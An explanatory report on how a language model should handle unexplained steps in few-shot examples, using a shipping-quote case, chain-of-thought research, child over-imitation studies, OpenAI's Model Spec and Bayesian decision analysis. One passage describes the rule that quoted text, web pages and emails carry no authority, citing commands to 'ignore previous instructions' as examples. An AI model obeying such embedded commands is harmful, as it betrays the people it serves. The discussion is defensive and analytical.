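# Should a model imitate reasoning steps in its examples that it cannot justify

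## The question and a worked example

Few-shot prompting means showing a language model a few solved examples before asking it a new question. For example, a user might paste in three old product descriptions to get new ones in the same house style, or work through two invoices by hand before asking the model to check the rest. Examples often show the model what sort of answer to give more quickly than instructions would, but they also pass on anything their author got wrong or left unexplained. When the reasoning in an example contains a step with no visible reason behind it, the model can repeat the step in its own answer, leave it out, or mention it to the user. The right choice is not obvious, because the step may have a reason that the example doesn't show.

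A solved example placed in the prompt is called a *demonstration*. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the use of demonstrations in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They gave the model tasks and demonstrations only as text, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Learning a task from the prompt alone is called *in-context learning*. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a way to activate knowledge the model gained in training. It calls a prompt zero-shot if it has no demonstrations, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot if it has several.

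Early demonstrations contained only a question and an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the reasoning between them. In its best-known example, the demonstration asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the demonstration gave only the answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27. When the demonstration also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer. When the reasoning came after the answer, models did about as well as with no reasoning at all.

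Wei and colleagues use "chain of thought" for both the reasoning in a demonstration and the reasoning the model writes. The two need separate names here because the question is how one affects the other. In this report, a *rationale* is the reasoning between a demonstration's question and its answer, and a *chain of thought* is the steps a model writes before its own answer.

A model can produce a chain of thought without any demonstration. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the simplest method, which is to add a request for reasoning to the question. *Reasoning models* do it by default, because their developers have trained them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run that rewarded a model for correct final answers and for keeping its reasoning in a marked-off space, and gave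 it no human reasoning to imitate. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference in behaviour with a riddle about something dark in the morning that is ground and then drowned. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and justifies it line by line, while a reasoning system considers a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. A model trained to reason has less need of demonstrations to learn how to solve a problem, but they can still show it what the user wants.

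### Two shipping quotes

Suppose a user pastes two finished shipping quotes into a prompt and asks for a third.

| Weight | Price per kg | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | 3 euros | add 2 to the weight, 8 × 3 | 24 euros |
| 4 kg | 5 euros | add 2 to the weight, 6 × 5 | 30 euros |
| 10 kg | 3 euros | ? | ? |

The model answers 36 euros (12 × 3) if it copies the step and 30 euros (10 × 3) if it ignores it. The prompt doesn't explain the extra 2 kg, and general knowledge about shipping doesn't settle whether to add them. Adding them is therefore an *unjustified step*, meaning one for which the model can find no reason in the prompt or in what it knows.

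The totals do rule out some explanations. Plain multiplication would have given 18 and 20 euros, so the quotes are 6 and 10 euros too high. A flat handling fee would have added the same amount to both. A percentage surcharge would have added the same proportion, but the first quote is a third higher and the second is half again as high. Adding 2 kg to each weight fits both quotes, though it is still unclear what the 2 kg represent.

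The extra 2 kg may be a packaging allowance that the firm adds to the weight of every parcel. The step would then be a *convention*, which looks arbitrary but which whoever wrote the examples wants followed. The allowance could as well have been 1 or 3 kg, and the right price for the new parcel is 36 euros. Or the clerk may have added the weight of a box that was already on the scale, and done so both times. The step is then a *systematic flaw*, the same mistake made in the same way in every demonstration. A model can copy it as a rule, but the right price is 30 euros and two customers have paid too much. Or the step may be valid and the clerk left out the reason. Perhaps the listed weights are for the bare goods, and both orders went out in a 2 kg crate. In that case 36 euros is right if the new parcel needs the same crate and wrong if it travels in a paper bag. If the examples had included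 the reason, the model could have worked out when the step doesn't apply.

A related ambiguity arises when the examples in a prompt fit more than one rule. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, use a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The answer is Washington if the rule is "capital" and New York if it is "largest city". Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul instead removes most of the doubt. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, deliberately built such ambiguous prompts. In one, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. When the two rules disagreed, as with a positive restaurant review,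 the GPT-3 models they tested leaned strongly towards sentiment.

Unlike the examples in these prompts, which two rules explain equally well, the shipping quotes do not fit plain multiplication. The model knows how the clerk got the totals, but not whether the user wants the new total worked out the same way. More examples of the same sort therefore help less than they do with capitals and cities. A third quote with the extra 2 kg would make a one-off slip less likely, but it would not show whether the firm adds an allowance or the clerk makes the same mistake every time. A line from the firm's tariff or clarification from the user would settle the matter.

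The table omits two other kinds of unjustified step. An *unsystematic flaw* is a mistake that differs from one demonstration to the next. If the first quote added 2 to the weight and the second multiplied 4 by 5 and got 25, the two errors would share no rule that a model could imitate. An *irrelevant remark* is true but does not help reach the answer, such as a mention halfway through the sum that Lisbon lies on the Tagus.

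Both occur in real prompts. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) list crowd-sourced examples, dialogue systems and machine-written text as sources of bad steps. For their experiments, they inserted such steps into rationales and kept every question and answer correct. One of their demonstrations interrupts an addition in base 9 (arithmetic with only the digits 0 to 8) to list the five oceans. Another inserts "13 + 8 = 21" into a sum that doesn't need it, and the next line continues without using the result. The extra 2 kg, however, affect the total, so anyone who copies them also changes the price.

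### Copy, ignore, flag

The model can respond to the unjustified step in three basic ways. It can *copy* the step by applying it to the new question, which gives 36 euros, *ignore* it, which gives 30, or *flag* it by telling the user about it. Sometimes the model only flags the step, asking what the 2 kg are for and quoting no price until the user replies. More often, it also gives a price. It can answer 36 euros and note that this includes 2 kg that the earlier quotes do not explain, answer 30 and note that it left them out, or give both prices and say when each applies. The model therefore makes one decision about the price and another about whether to mention the step, and it can get either one wrong while getting the other right.

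Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a similar division for a related case. They altered one step in a model's own chain of thought, cut off the rest and made the model continue. It could then pass over the altered step and reach the right answer ("silent bypass"), point out the error in writing and recover ("self-correction"), or follow the step to a wrong answer ("error propagation"). These outcomes correspond only roughly to ignoring, flagging and copying. Jia and Mu knew that their altered steps were wrong, whereas copying the 2 kg may be right. Self-correction also happens inside the chain of thought, which *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes as internal in modern reasoning models. A model that questions the 2 kg in its reasoning but prints only "36 euros" has not flagged the problem to the user.

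In their work, two human annotators agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. A language model was much less consistent at separating bypass from self-correction. Among the answers that had recovered, the share it labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. The shipping example has the same measurement problem. Anyone can tell 36 from 30, but whether the phrase "billed at 12 kg" counts as telling the user about the step depends on the definition used.

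### Form and content

"Imitating a demonstration" can mean copying the form of its rationale (the layout, length and order of steps) or copying its content, meaning the inferences themselves. An answer that reads "10 kg at 3 euros per kg: take the weight, 10 × 3 = 30" has the form of the shipping quotes but omits their odd step. A long paragraph on freight pricing that ends in 12 × 3 = 36 has the same content as the quotes in a different form.

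In experiments, models often copy the format of a demonstration without copying its reasoning. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote demonstrations with nonsensical reasoning. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. Sound reasoning would be 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The nonsense version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The model copied the step-by-step format of such demonstrations, but its own steps were mostly sound. Wang and colleagues concluded that the rationales mainly set a format, and that the model's ability to reason came from its earlier training. They also noted that if the user had wanted the odd reasoning, the model would have failed the task. The behaviour that protects a user from a clerk's mistake will also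 drop a packaging allowance that the user wanted. However, *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that do copy intermediate steps directly from a demonstration.

Training can also make a model sound more like a careful reasoner without making it more accurate, though training changes the weights and so is not in-context learning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model on long chains of thought from which they had deleted 67% of the steps. Afterwards, the model used words typical of careful reasoning, such as "wait", 45 times as often, and its answers were nine times as long. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 56.7% to 53.5%.

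The distinction affects how much one can trust a test that scores only final answers. Such a test will catch a model that copies the extra 2 kg, because the total changes, but it can miss a model that copies a dead end like "13 + 8 = 21".

### What "cannot justify" can mean

A model may be unable to justify a step because it can show that the step is wrong. If the prompt also contained the firm's tariff, and the tariff set the price by the weight on the scale alone, the model could point to the line that the quotes violate. Pure arithmetic gives clearer cases, such as a rationale containing 6 + 2 = 9. However, the fact that 24 is not 6 × 3 proves only that the clerk did something other than multiply weight by price, not that the firm has no right to charge 24 euros.

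In the example as it stands, the model finds no reason either way. Nothing supports the extra 2 kg and nothing contradicts them.

There may also be a reason that the model cannot find. It may lack information, such as a contract with the carrier that isn't in the prompt, or the skill to follow a compressed step in an expert's proof. The model can't tell this apart from the case in which no reason exists, because its search fails in both. How strongly that failure counts against the step depends on how likely the model was to find a reason if one existed. A capable model would almost certainly find the justification for a correct sum in base 9, so its failure is good evidence of a mistake. It has no particular grounds to expect that it could find the reason for one firm's billing habits, so the 2 kg may be correct.

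## The arguments for copying, ignoring and flagging, and what published norms say

The model has to fill in the last row of the table without knowing what the extra 2 kg are for. An argument for copying, ignoring or flagging the step has to hold for a model that cannot tell which firm it is working for, even though either price can look obvious to someone thinking of a particular firm.

### The case for copying

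Whoever wrote the examples probably knows more about the job than the model does. The firm has a tariff, a contract with its carrier and a history of complaints about broken goods, while the model has two rows of a table. OpenAI gives this lack of information as one reason for writing detailed rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or the safeguards outside the model.

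Examples are also often the only written record of a house rule. An accounts department may round each line of an invoice before adding the lines together, and a laboratory may throw away the first reading from an instrument. New staff learn such habits from old files, and someone who pastes those files into a prompt expects the model to do the same. A model that accepted only the steps it could justify would learn little about the firm, because it would have taken most of those steps anyway.

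If software reads a model's output, that is a practical reason to keep comments out of the total, but it doesn't justify copying the step. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) notes that some developers feed a model's output to an application, which typically needs a precise format. A billing program that expects a number may fail on "36, but please check the extra 2 kg", but it would accept 30 as readily as 36.

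A model that defers to the author may copy a mistake. The clerk knows far more about the firm than the model does but may still have counted a box twice. The person who supplied the examples may also not have written them. A manager who knows the tariff might paste in the clerk's quotes without reading the working, in which case nobody who knows the tariff has approved the extra 2 kg. Deference makes most sense where the firm decides what counts as correct, as it does with its own prices, and little sense in arithmetic, since no contract with a carrier could make 4 × 5 equal 25.

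### The case for ignoring

People who ask for a price want the correct one, and they supply examples to help the model find it. If the clerk counted the box twice, a model that copies the step overcharges a third customer by 6 euros, when it could have got the price right by multiplying two numbers.

Copying can also make the mistake harder to find. The new quote will probably go into the same folder as the old ones, so the next person who needs examples will find three quotes with an extra 2 kg, and someone later will find thirty. The step will look better established each time, although nobody has checked it since the clerk's first quote. The later quotes are copies, so they provide no independent evidence that the step is right.

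If the firm does charge for packaging, though, ignoring the step costs it 6 euros on this parcel, and the user may never find out why. Thirty euros is a believable price (it is also the total of the second quote), and nothing in the answer shows that the model dropped a rule. OpenAI warns against this sort of silent correction in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec. It says a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, because it puts its own judgement in place of the person's (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

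Ignoring the step is also risky. Both quotes contradict plain multiplication, so a model that answers 30 assumes that the clerk made the same mistake twice. Ignoring a step is much safer when the model can check it, as with 4 × 5 = 25. The model can leave out a step that does not affect the answer, such as the list of oceans, without risk.

### How children treat unexplained steps

Children face a similar choice when an adult shows them how to do something and includes actions with no visible purpose. Psychologists call the copying of useless actions *over-imitation*.

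Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, showed 3- and 4-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. Some of the actions were useless, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier kept it away from the reward. Observers could see the barrier when the box was transparent, but when it was opaque they couldn't tell which actions mattered. The chimpanzees copied the useless actions on the opaque box and tended to skip them on the transparent one, while the children copied them on both.

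In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to stop children from copying unnecessary actions. They first trained 3- to 5-year-olds to point out such actions, like tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing its lid, and praised correct answers. The same children then copied unnecessary actions on unfamiliar puzzle boxes, even after the experimenter had told them to leave out anything silly or extra. They mostly stopped when the unnecessary action involved an object that did not touch the box. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions on a new object are part of how it works.

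Younger children can also do the reverse and leave out an adult's mistakes. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys. Some watched an adult try and fail to do something with each toy. For example, the adult tried to pull apart a small dumbbell, but their hands slipped off the ends. Although these infants had never seen the intended actions succeed, they completed them on about four of the five toys, about as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same slipping movements. Infants were six times as likely to pull the dumbbell apart after watching a person as after watching the device.

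The contrast between the two boxes applies well to prompts. Copying is more reasonable when the learner cannot see how a step works. The model cannot see the reason for the 2 kg, as with the opaque box, but it can see that 6 + 2 = 9 is wrong, as with the transparent one. Meltzoff's infants also show that someone can learn from a demonstration without reproducing it if the aim is clear. The shipping quotes leave part of the aim unclear, since the clerk may have meant to charge for packaging.

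The comparison fails in other ways. The infants could see hands slipping, whereas a finished row in a table shows no sign of effort or surprise. Over-imitation delayed the children by a few seconds, while the 2 kg change what a customer pays. The experiments also show what children do, not what an assistant should do, and Lyons and colleagues treat over-imitation as the downside of a generally useful way to learn about unfamiliar objects. A language model can also ask, which an 18-month-old largely cannot.

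### The case for flagging

A model that silently copies or ignores a step it cannot justify keeps something from the user. If it writes "10 + 2 = 12, 12 × 3 = 36" as its working, a customer will assume that someone has a reason for billing 12 kg, because readers normally take written working as the writer's reasons. The model's only reason is that the earlier quotes also added 2 kg. It could disclose this in one clause by writing "12 kg, adding 2 kg as in the earlier quotes", although whether models reliably disclose what influenced them is a separate, empirical question.

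This argument has less force when the reader supplied the step. An employee who fills in a company form does not vouch for its design, and a clerk who gets back working in their own style knows where that style came from. The argument matters most when the answer goes to someone who has not seen the examples, such as the customer or the firm's auditor.

Flagging is also the only response that can get the missing fact from someone who knows it. A model could reason about packaging at length and still not know what the 2 kg represent, but the clerk could explain it briefly.

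One objection to flagging is that it takes up people's time, and any demonstration is full of arbitrary choices. The shipping quotes are in euros, put the weight before the price and describe the working in half a line. A model that asked about every such choice would be of little use. People also stop reading warnings that are usually pointless. OpenAI warns in its Model Spec that too many requests for approval of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Even caveats that need no reply can annoy people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a reduction in unnecessary caveats among the improvements in a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the company's chat models.

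The burden on the user depends largely on how the model flags the step. If the model asks a question before answering, the user has to reply and wait, whereas a note beside a usable price takes a few seconds to read. One note at the top is enough for two hundred parcels. If a program reads the output, the developer can add a separate field for remarks, or the model can raise the matter while the developer is still writing the prompt. Steps that do not affect the answer rarely need a mention. Whether a flag is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, but the extra 2 kg are a better candidate than most steps, because they change the total and a short note would be enough.

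Sometimes a model has no room for a note, as when a developer's prompt requires a bare number and nobody will read the model's reasoning. The model must then copy or ignore the unjustified step without saying which, and the arguments for flagging don't apply.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since publishing it in 2024. The October 2025 version details how a model should decide which instructions to follow. According to OpenAI's release notes, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18 and made minor edits, and the August 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how to handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the new version with an older one and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

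The Spec describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect it, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that only actual use can show how closely they do. The Spec is therefore evidence of what one large developer thinks a model should do with an unjustified step, but it provides little evidence of what models do.

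In the October 2025 version, OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Source | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override | The duty to consider what the user means as well as the literal words |
| System | OpenAI's own rules and messages | None needed |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | "Return only the price" |
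| User | The person using it, plus defaults that only an explicit instruction can override | "Price a 10 kg parcel"; the default of being truthful |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | The usual style and layout of an answer |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool outputs, quoted or untrusted text | The two old quotes, if they arrive in one of these forms |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then sets aside those that conflict with higher-level instructions, those that a later message at the same level replaces, and those it suspects are mistaken. The model has some reason to suspect that the 2 kg is a mistake, so the last test alone would seem to favour ignoring it. But OpenAI ties that test to a longer rule about following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, which requires more than quietly leaving the 2 kg out.

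Under that rule, the model should consider the intent behind a request, the context and the plausible unstated preferences of the people involved. It should take special care with possible mistakes, and OpenAI gives the examples of a user who forgets the word "not" and one who gives contradictory information. The model should then lean towards asking for confirmation before any "potentially costly actions". A wrong price in a chat window does little harm, because the user can still check it. Emailing the quote to a customer is harder to undo, so an agent that sends quotes by itself has a stronger reason to ask first. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision makes the rule on side effects a user-level principle, which means a user can override it with an explicit instruction, for instance by telling the agent to send every quote without checking.

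When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to offer "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. For the parcel, a robust answer would give both prices and say when each applies. The safe guess is less clear, since quoting 36 euros may lose the order and quoting 30 may lose money on it. The model should also assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person and avoid trivial questions, which rules out asking why the table is in euros. OpenAI describes a good assistant as a conscientious employee who pushes back politely and then respects the user's decision.

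The rules on honesty matter most where a demonstration contains something false. In its March 2026 essay on the Spec, OpenAI distinguishes defaults such as tone, which context can change, from defaults such as truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can override. A demonstration is a kind of context, so it can change an answer's layout, but it cannot by itself permit the model to state a falsehood. If an example contains 6 + 2 = 9, the model can keep the example's format and write 8.

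The extra 2 kg are less clear-cut, because "12 × 3 = 36" is true. But the user may assume the model has grounds to believe that 36 euros is the correct price. The 2025 versions of the Spec define lying to include deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A manager who never read the working might learn a lot from a note about the extra 2 kg, though a clerk who adds 2 kg to every parcel would learn nothing from it. An answer of only "36 euros" also leaves out the uncertainty, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty in the newest revision as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

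The same revision adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want. Mowshowitz summarizes its advice as adjusting to the context without generalizing too far from it or overriding the details of the request. Both parts of this advice apply to the parcel, because the old quotes are good evidence of how this firm writes quotes but weaker evidence that a parcel in a paper bag should carry the same 2 kg.

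### Examples that have no authority

The bottom row of the table is hard to reconcile with how developers use examples. They often supply demonstrations as an invented conversation, in which a user message describes a parcel and an assistant message gives the finished quote. OpenAI explicitly allows developers to send assistant messages that the assistant never generated. Other people put their examples in quotation marks or an attached file. In all of these forms, the examples have no authority by default, and under the October 2025 text the model should ignore them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. Read literally, this rule means that ten examples carefully written by a developer give the model no guidance on their own.

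That reading confuses obeying a text with learning from it. The rule is mainly meant to stop the model from obeying orders in a web page or an email. The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, made the distinction explicit. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, quotes its rule that the model must treat instructions in quoted text "as information rather than instructions to follow". A finished shipping quote is information about how the firm calculates prices and contains no orders. The instruction with authority is the request to price a new parcel. The model has to interpret that request in context, so it can use the old quotes to work out what "price" means at this firm.

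Developers can also give their examples authority explicitly, by writing something like "follow the method in these examples", and they may be able to do so implicitly. According to OpenAI's release notes, the October 2025 revision lets a model treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. It would be odd to allow this for a search result but not for examples the developer wrote. Still, the rule is about tools, and applying it to examples is an inference.

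Implied intent therefore shows that the developer wants the model to follow the examples, but not in which respects. A developer who supplies the shipping quotes surely wants the same layout, probably wants the same method and does not want the clerk's mistakes. The 2 kg could be part of the method or a mistake.

Assistant messages raise a further difficulty because the label does not show who wrote them, and the text could be identical whether it came from the developer or the model. If the developer wrote the earlier quotes, the 2 kg are evidence of what the firm wants. If the model produced them earlier in a real conversation, the 2 kg may be its own error, and the user's failure to object is weak evidence of approval.

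Under another rule in the October 2025 text, lower-level content, including the assistant's own earlier messages, should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. Read broadly, this could stop a model from using examples to interpret anything a developer writes. But OpenAI's illustrations are narrower. They cover commands to ignore previous instructions, moral pressure, and clever arguments about what the Spec really means. On the narrower reading, examples may influence how the model prices a parcel, but they cannot weaken its default of being truthful, so it should not write 6 + 2 = 9 even if ten demonstrations do.

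These rules allow either price for the third quote, as long as the model states its assumption. Thirty-six euros is closer to the only evidence of how the firm charges, so 36 with a short note about the 2 kg probably fits the rules best in an ordinary chat. A developer who wants 36 without the note can put "Add 2 kg to every parcel for packaging" in the instructions, which gives the step both a reason and the developer's authority.

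## When copying an unexplained step is a sensible inference

If the prompt has no such instruction, the model has to judge from the quotes how likely it is that the firm wants the extra 2 kg. According to an influential theory of in-context learning, language models make this kind of judgement whenever they learn from demonstrations.

### Inferring the task from the examples

A biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. During training, a model predicts the next word better if it works out that it is reading a biography, so it learns to infer the kind of text from the first few sentences. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that this ability also lets a model learn from a prompt. Their example lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was".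 GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely next word, though nobody trained it to learn from such lists. On their account, it infers which task produced the examples and answers accordingly.

The model doesn't have to settle on a single task. It can weigh up every task that might have produced the examples:

P(answer | prompt) = the sum, over all tasks, of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

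Here P(answer | prompt) means the probability of the answer given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the last term:

P(task | prompt) is proportional to P(task) × P(prompt | task)

P(task) is the *prior*, the probability of the task before the model has read the examples. P(prompt | task) measures how well the task predicts those examples. A task therefore becomes more probable with every example that it predicts better than other tasks do.

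Xie and colleagues proved that, for text from a simplified statistical process, this kind of predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as the examples accumulate. The proof requires examples of the right task to differ from those of every other task by more than the noise that comes from stringing unrelated examples together. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial text built from five underlying patterns. The networks became more accurate with more and longer examples, but failed on prompts built from patterns absent from their training text. By the same logic, a language model can infer a packaging allowance only if its training has made that kind of rule a possibility.

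### Probabilities for the shipping quotes

Suppose that, before reading any quotes, the model assigns a 2% probability to a convention of adding 2 kg, 2% to a clerk who adds 2 kg by mistake every time, and 96% to independent slips, where each oddity in a quote is a separate accident. Slips can take many forms, so suppose that under this last explanation any one quote has a 5% chance of containing this exact step. Under the other two, every quote contains it. The numbers are made up, but the pattern they produce does not depend much on the exact values.

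After one quote with the extra 2 kg, the convention and the systematic flaw each still have a weight of 0.02, while the weight of independent slips falls to 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. The weights total 0.088, so the probability of a convention is 0.02 / 0.088, or about 23%. A second such quote multiplies the weight of slips by 0.05 again, reducing it to 0.0024 and raising the probability of a convention to 47%.

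| Quotes with the extra 2 kg | Convention | Systematic flaw | Independent slips | Chance that the clerk's next quote adds 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 96% | 9% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 55% | 48% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Repetition soon rules out slips. The convention and the systematic flaw both predict every quote perfectly, so more quotes don't change the ratio between their probabilities. If the chance of a slip were 1% per quote instead of 5%, the convention's probability would rise faster, reaching 40% after the first quote, but would still level off at 50%.

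The last column shows why the theory of in-context learning doesn't settle what an assistant should do. Xie and colleagues found that a predictor loses little by confusing two tasks it can't distinguish, because such tasks lead to similar outputs. This holds for continuing the clerk's table, since the clerk will write 36 euros either way, but not for finding the right price. A model that only continues text comes to assign 36 a probability near 100%, while the chance that 36 is correct never passes 50%.

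The two explanations start out equally probable, and only evidence that is more likely under one than the other can change that. If the firm's website mentions a packaging charge, and such a mention is nine times as likely with the convention as without it, the probability that the convention exists rises from 50% to 90%. Quotes from a second clerk who had not seen the first one's files would also help, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

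The starting ratio of convention to consistent mistake matters just as much, and it differs from one kind of step to another. The quotes put the weight before the price, which is hard to explain as a mistake. If a convention is fifty times as likely as a consistent mistake, its probability levels off at 98% as examples accumulate, and a model can reasonably copy the column order after a quote or two. For 4 × 5 = 25, a mistake is more likely than a convention. The extra 2 kg is difficult to judge because both explanations are plausible.

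### When flagging is worth the interruption

The choice also depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that a wrong price costs 10, whether it is too high or too low, and that a flag costs 1 and settles the matter. If *p* is the chance of a convention, the average costs are:

| Response | Average cost | After one quote (*p* = 23%) | After two quotes (*p* = 47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 10 × (1 − *p*) | 7.7 | 5.3 |
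| Ignore | 10 × *p* | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Flag | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Flagging the step has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 10% and 90%. Below 10%, the model should ignore the step without comment, and above 90% it should copy the step.

The range shrinks as the penalty for interrupting rises. If the penalty is 3, flagging is best only when the probability of a convention is between 30% and 70%, so the model should ignore the step after one quote and flag it after two. At 5, half the penalty for a wrong price, the range disappears and the model should back the likelier explanation. With these priors, repetition can justify flagging the step instead of ignoring it, but it can't justify silent copying, whatever the penalty for flagging, because it never raises the probability of a convention above 50%.

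When one error costs more than the other, the range shifts to one side. If charging too little costs the firm only 2, while charging a customer too much still costs 10, a flag that costs 1 is worthwhile between 50% and 90%. After two quotes, the model would do slightly better to answer 30 euros without a flag.

The number of parcels matters more than any of this. For a batch of two hundred, the possible loss is 2,000, compared with the cost of a single flag. Flagging is therefore better unless the model is more than 99.9% sure either way.

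A note beside a price is less effective than a question because the user may not read it. If users read half the notes, a note that carries a penalty of 1 is worth adding only when the model's confidence in a price is between 20% and 80%. The model still has to choose which price to print.

### What a written instruction adds

An instruction such as "Add 2 kg to every parcel for packaging" is outside evidence that an unexplained step is a convention rather than a mistake. But instructions go out of date, and people paste in ones meant for another job. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) works out how much an ideal predictor gains from an instruction that may be wrong.

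A written description of a task can be characterized by two properties: its *reliability*, which is the probability that it is about the right task, and its *specificity*, which is how little it leaves open if it is. A predictor that reads the description should mix two priors. The prior that the description implies should get a weight equal to the description's reliability, and the prior that the predictor would have used without the description should get the remaining weight.

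To compare descriptions with demonstrations, Nguyen and colleagues use *effective sample size*, the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the predictor's error as much as the description does. They calculated it for linear regression, where the task is a hidden list of numbers. Each demonstration shows some random inputs and an output, which is the sum of each input times its hidden number, plus a little noise. The description is a guess at the hidden numbers.

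With five hidden numbers, a fully reliable description that gives each of them to within about 0.1 is worth about 106 demonstrations. If the same description is relevant only nine times in ten, it is worth about 4.7, and making it more specific barely helps. Before any demonstrations, the predictor has no way to detect whether this description is the one in ten that is wrong. Its best option is to multiply its guess by 0.9, which still leaves at least 19% of the error it would have made with no description. Four or five demonstrations alone would reduce the error that much.

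Demonstrations remove this limit because they let the predictor check the description. After 100 demonstrations, the unreliable description is worth a further 83.5. A vague description that is always relevant can also be worth 4.7 at the start, but after 100 demonstrations it is worth less than 0.5 because it has no precise information left to add.

An instruction and examples that agree therefore support each other. If the firm dropped its packaging allowance last year, recent quotes of 18 and 20 euros would show that the old instruction is out of date. However, Nguyen and colleagues assume in their model that a wrong description is unrelated to the demonstrations. If a clerk made a mistake in the quotes and wrote it down as a rule, the instruction and quotes would agree, but that would be no evidence that the rule is right.

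Nguyen and colleagues also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on these regression tasks. The networks received each description's guess but had to learn its reliability from training. They ended up weighting descriptions about as heavily as their training data warranted. Networks trained on descriptions that were relevant nine times in ten gave them a weight of about 0.88, even in tests where every description was relevant, and so gained only 60% of the possible benefit there.

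The opposite mismatch also caused harm. Networks trained only on relevant descriptions never learned to check them. When 10% of test descriptions were irrelevant, these networks did worse with a description than without one once they had six or more demonstrations. Networks avoided this problem when just 1% of their training descriptions were irrelevant. If the same holds for worked examples, training only on flawless ones would not teach a model to check their steps, though regression networks are weak evidence for that.

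### How close language models come to the ideal

Early tests of whether language models weigh evidence this way had mixed results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed small models a series of coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips, then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that they gave older flips less weight. Telling a model how biased the coin was had much less effect than showing it flips. A model that responded this way would follow the clerk's quotes over a line in the tariff.

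*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concluded that it is not. The researchers had models generate further data before making a prediction. Generated data contain no new information, so on average they should not change a Bayesian's prediction. But over long runs, the predictions of models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 drifted. In the coin-flip tests of *BayesBench* (2026), models generally updated in the right direction, but larger ones often became far too confident. Overconfidence is a particular danger with the shipping quotes, where a few repetitions can make a 50% chance look like a certainty.

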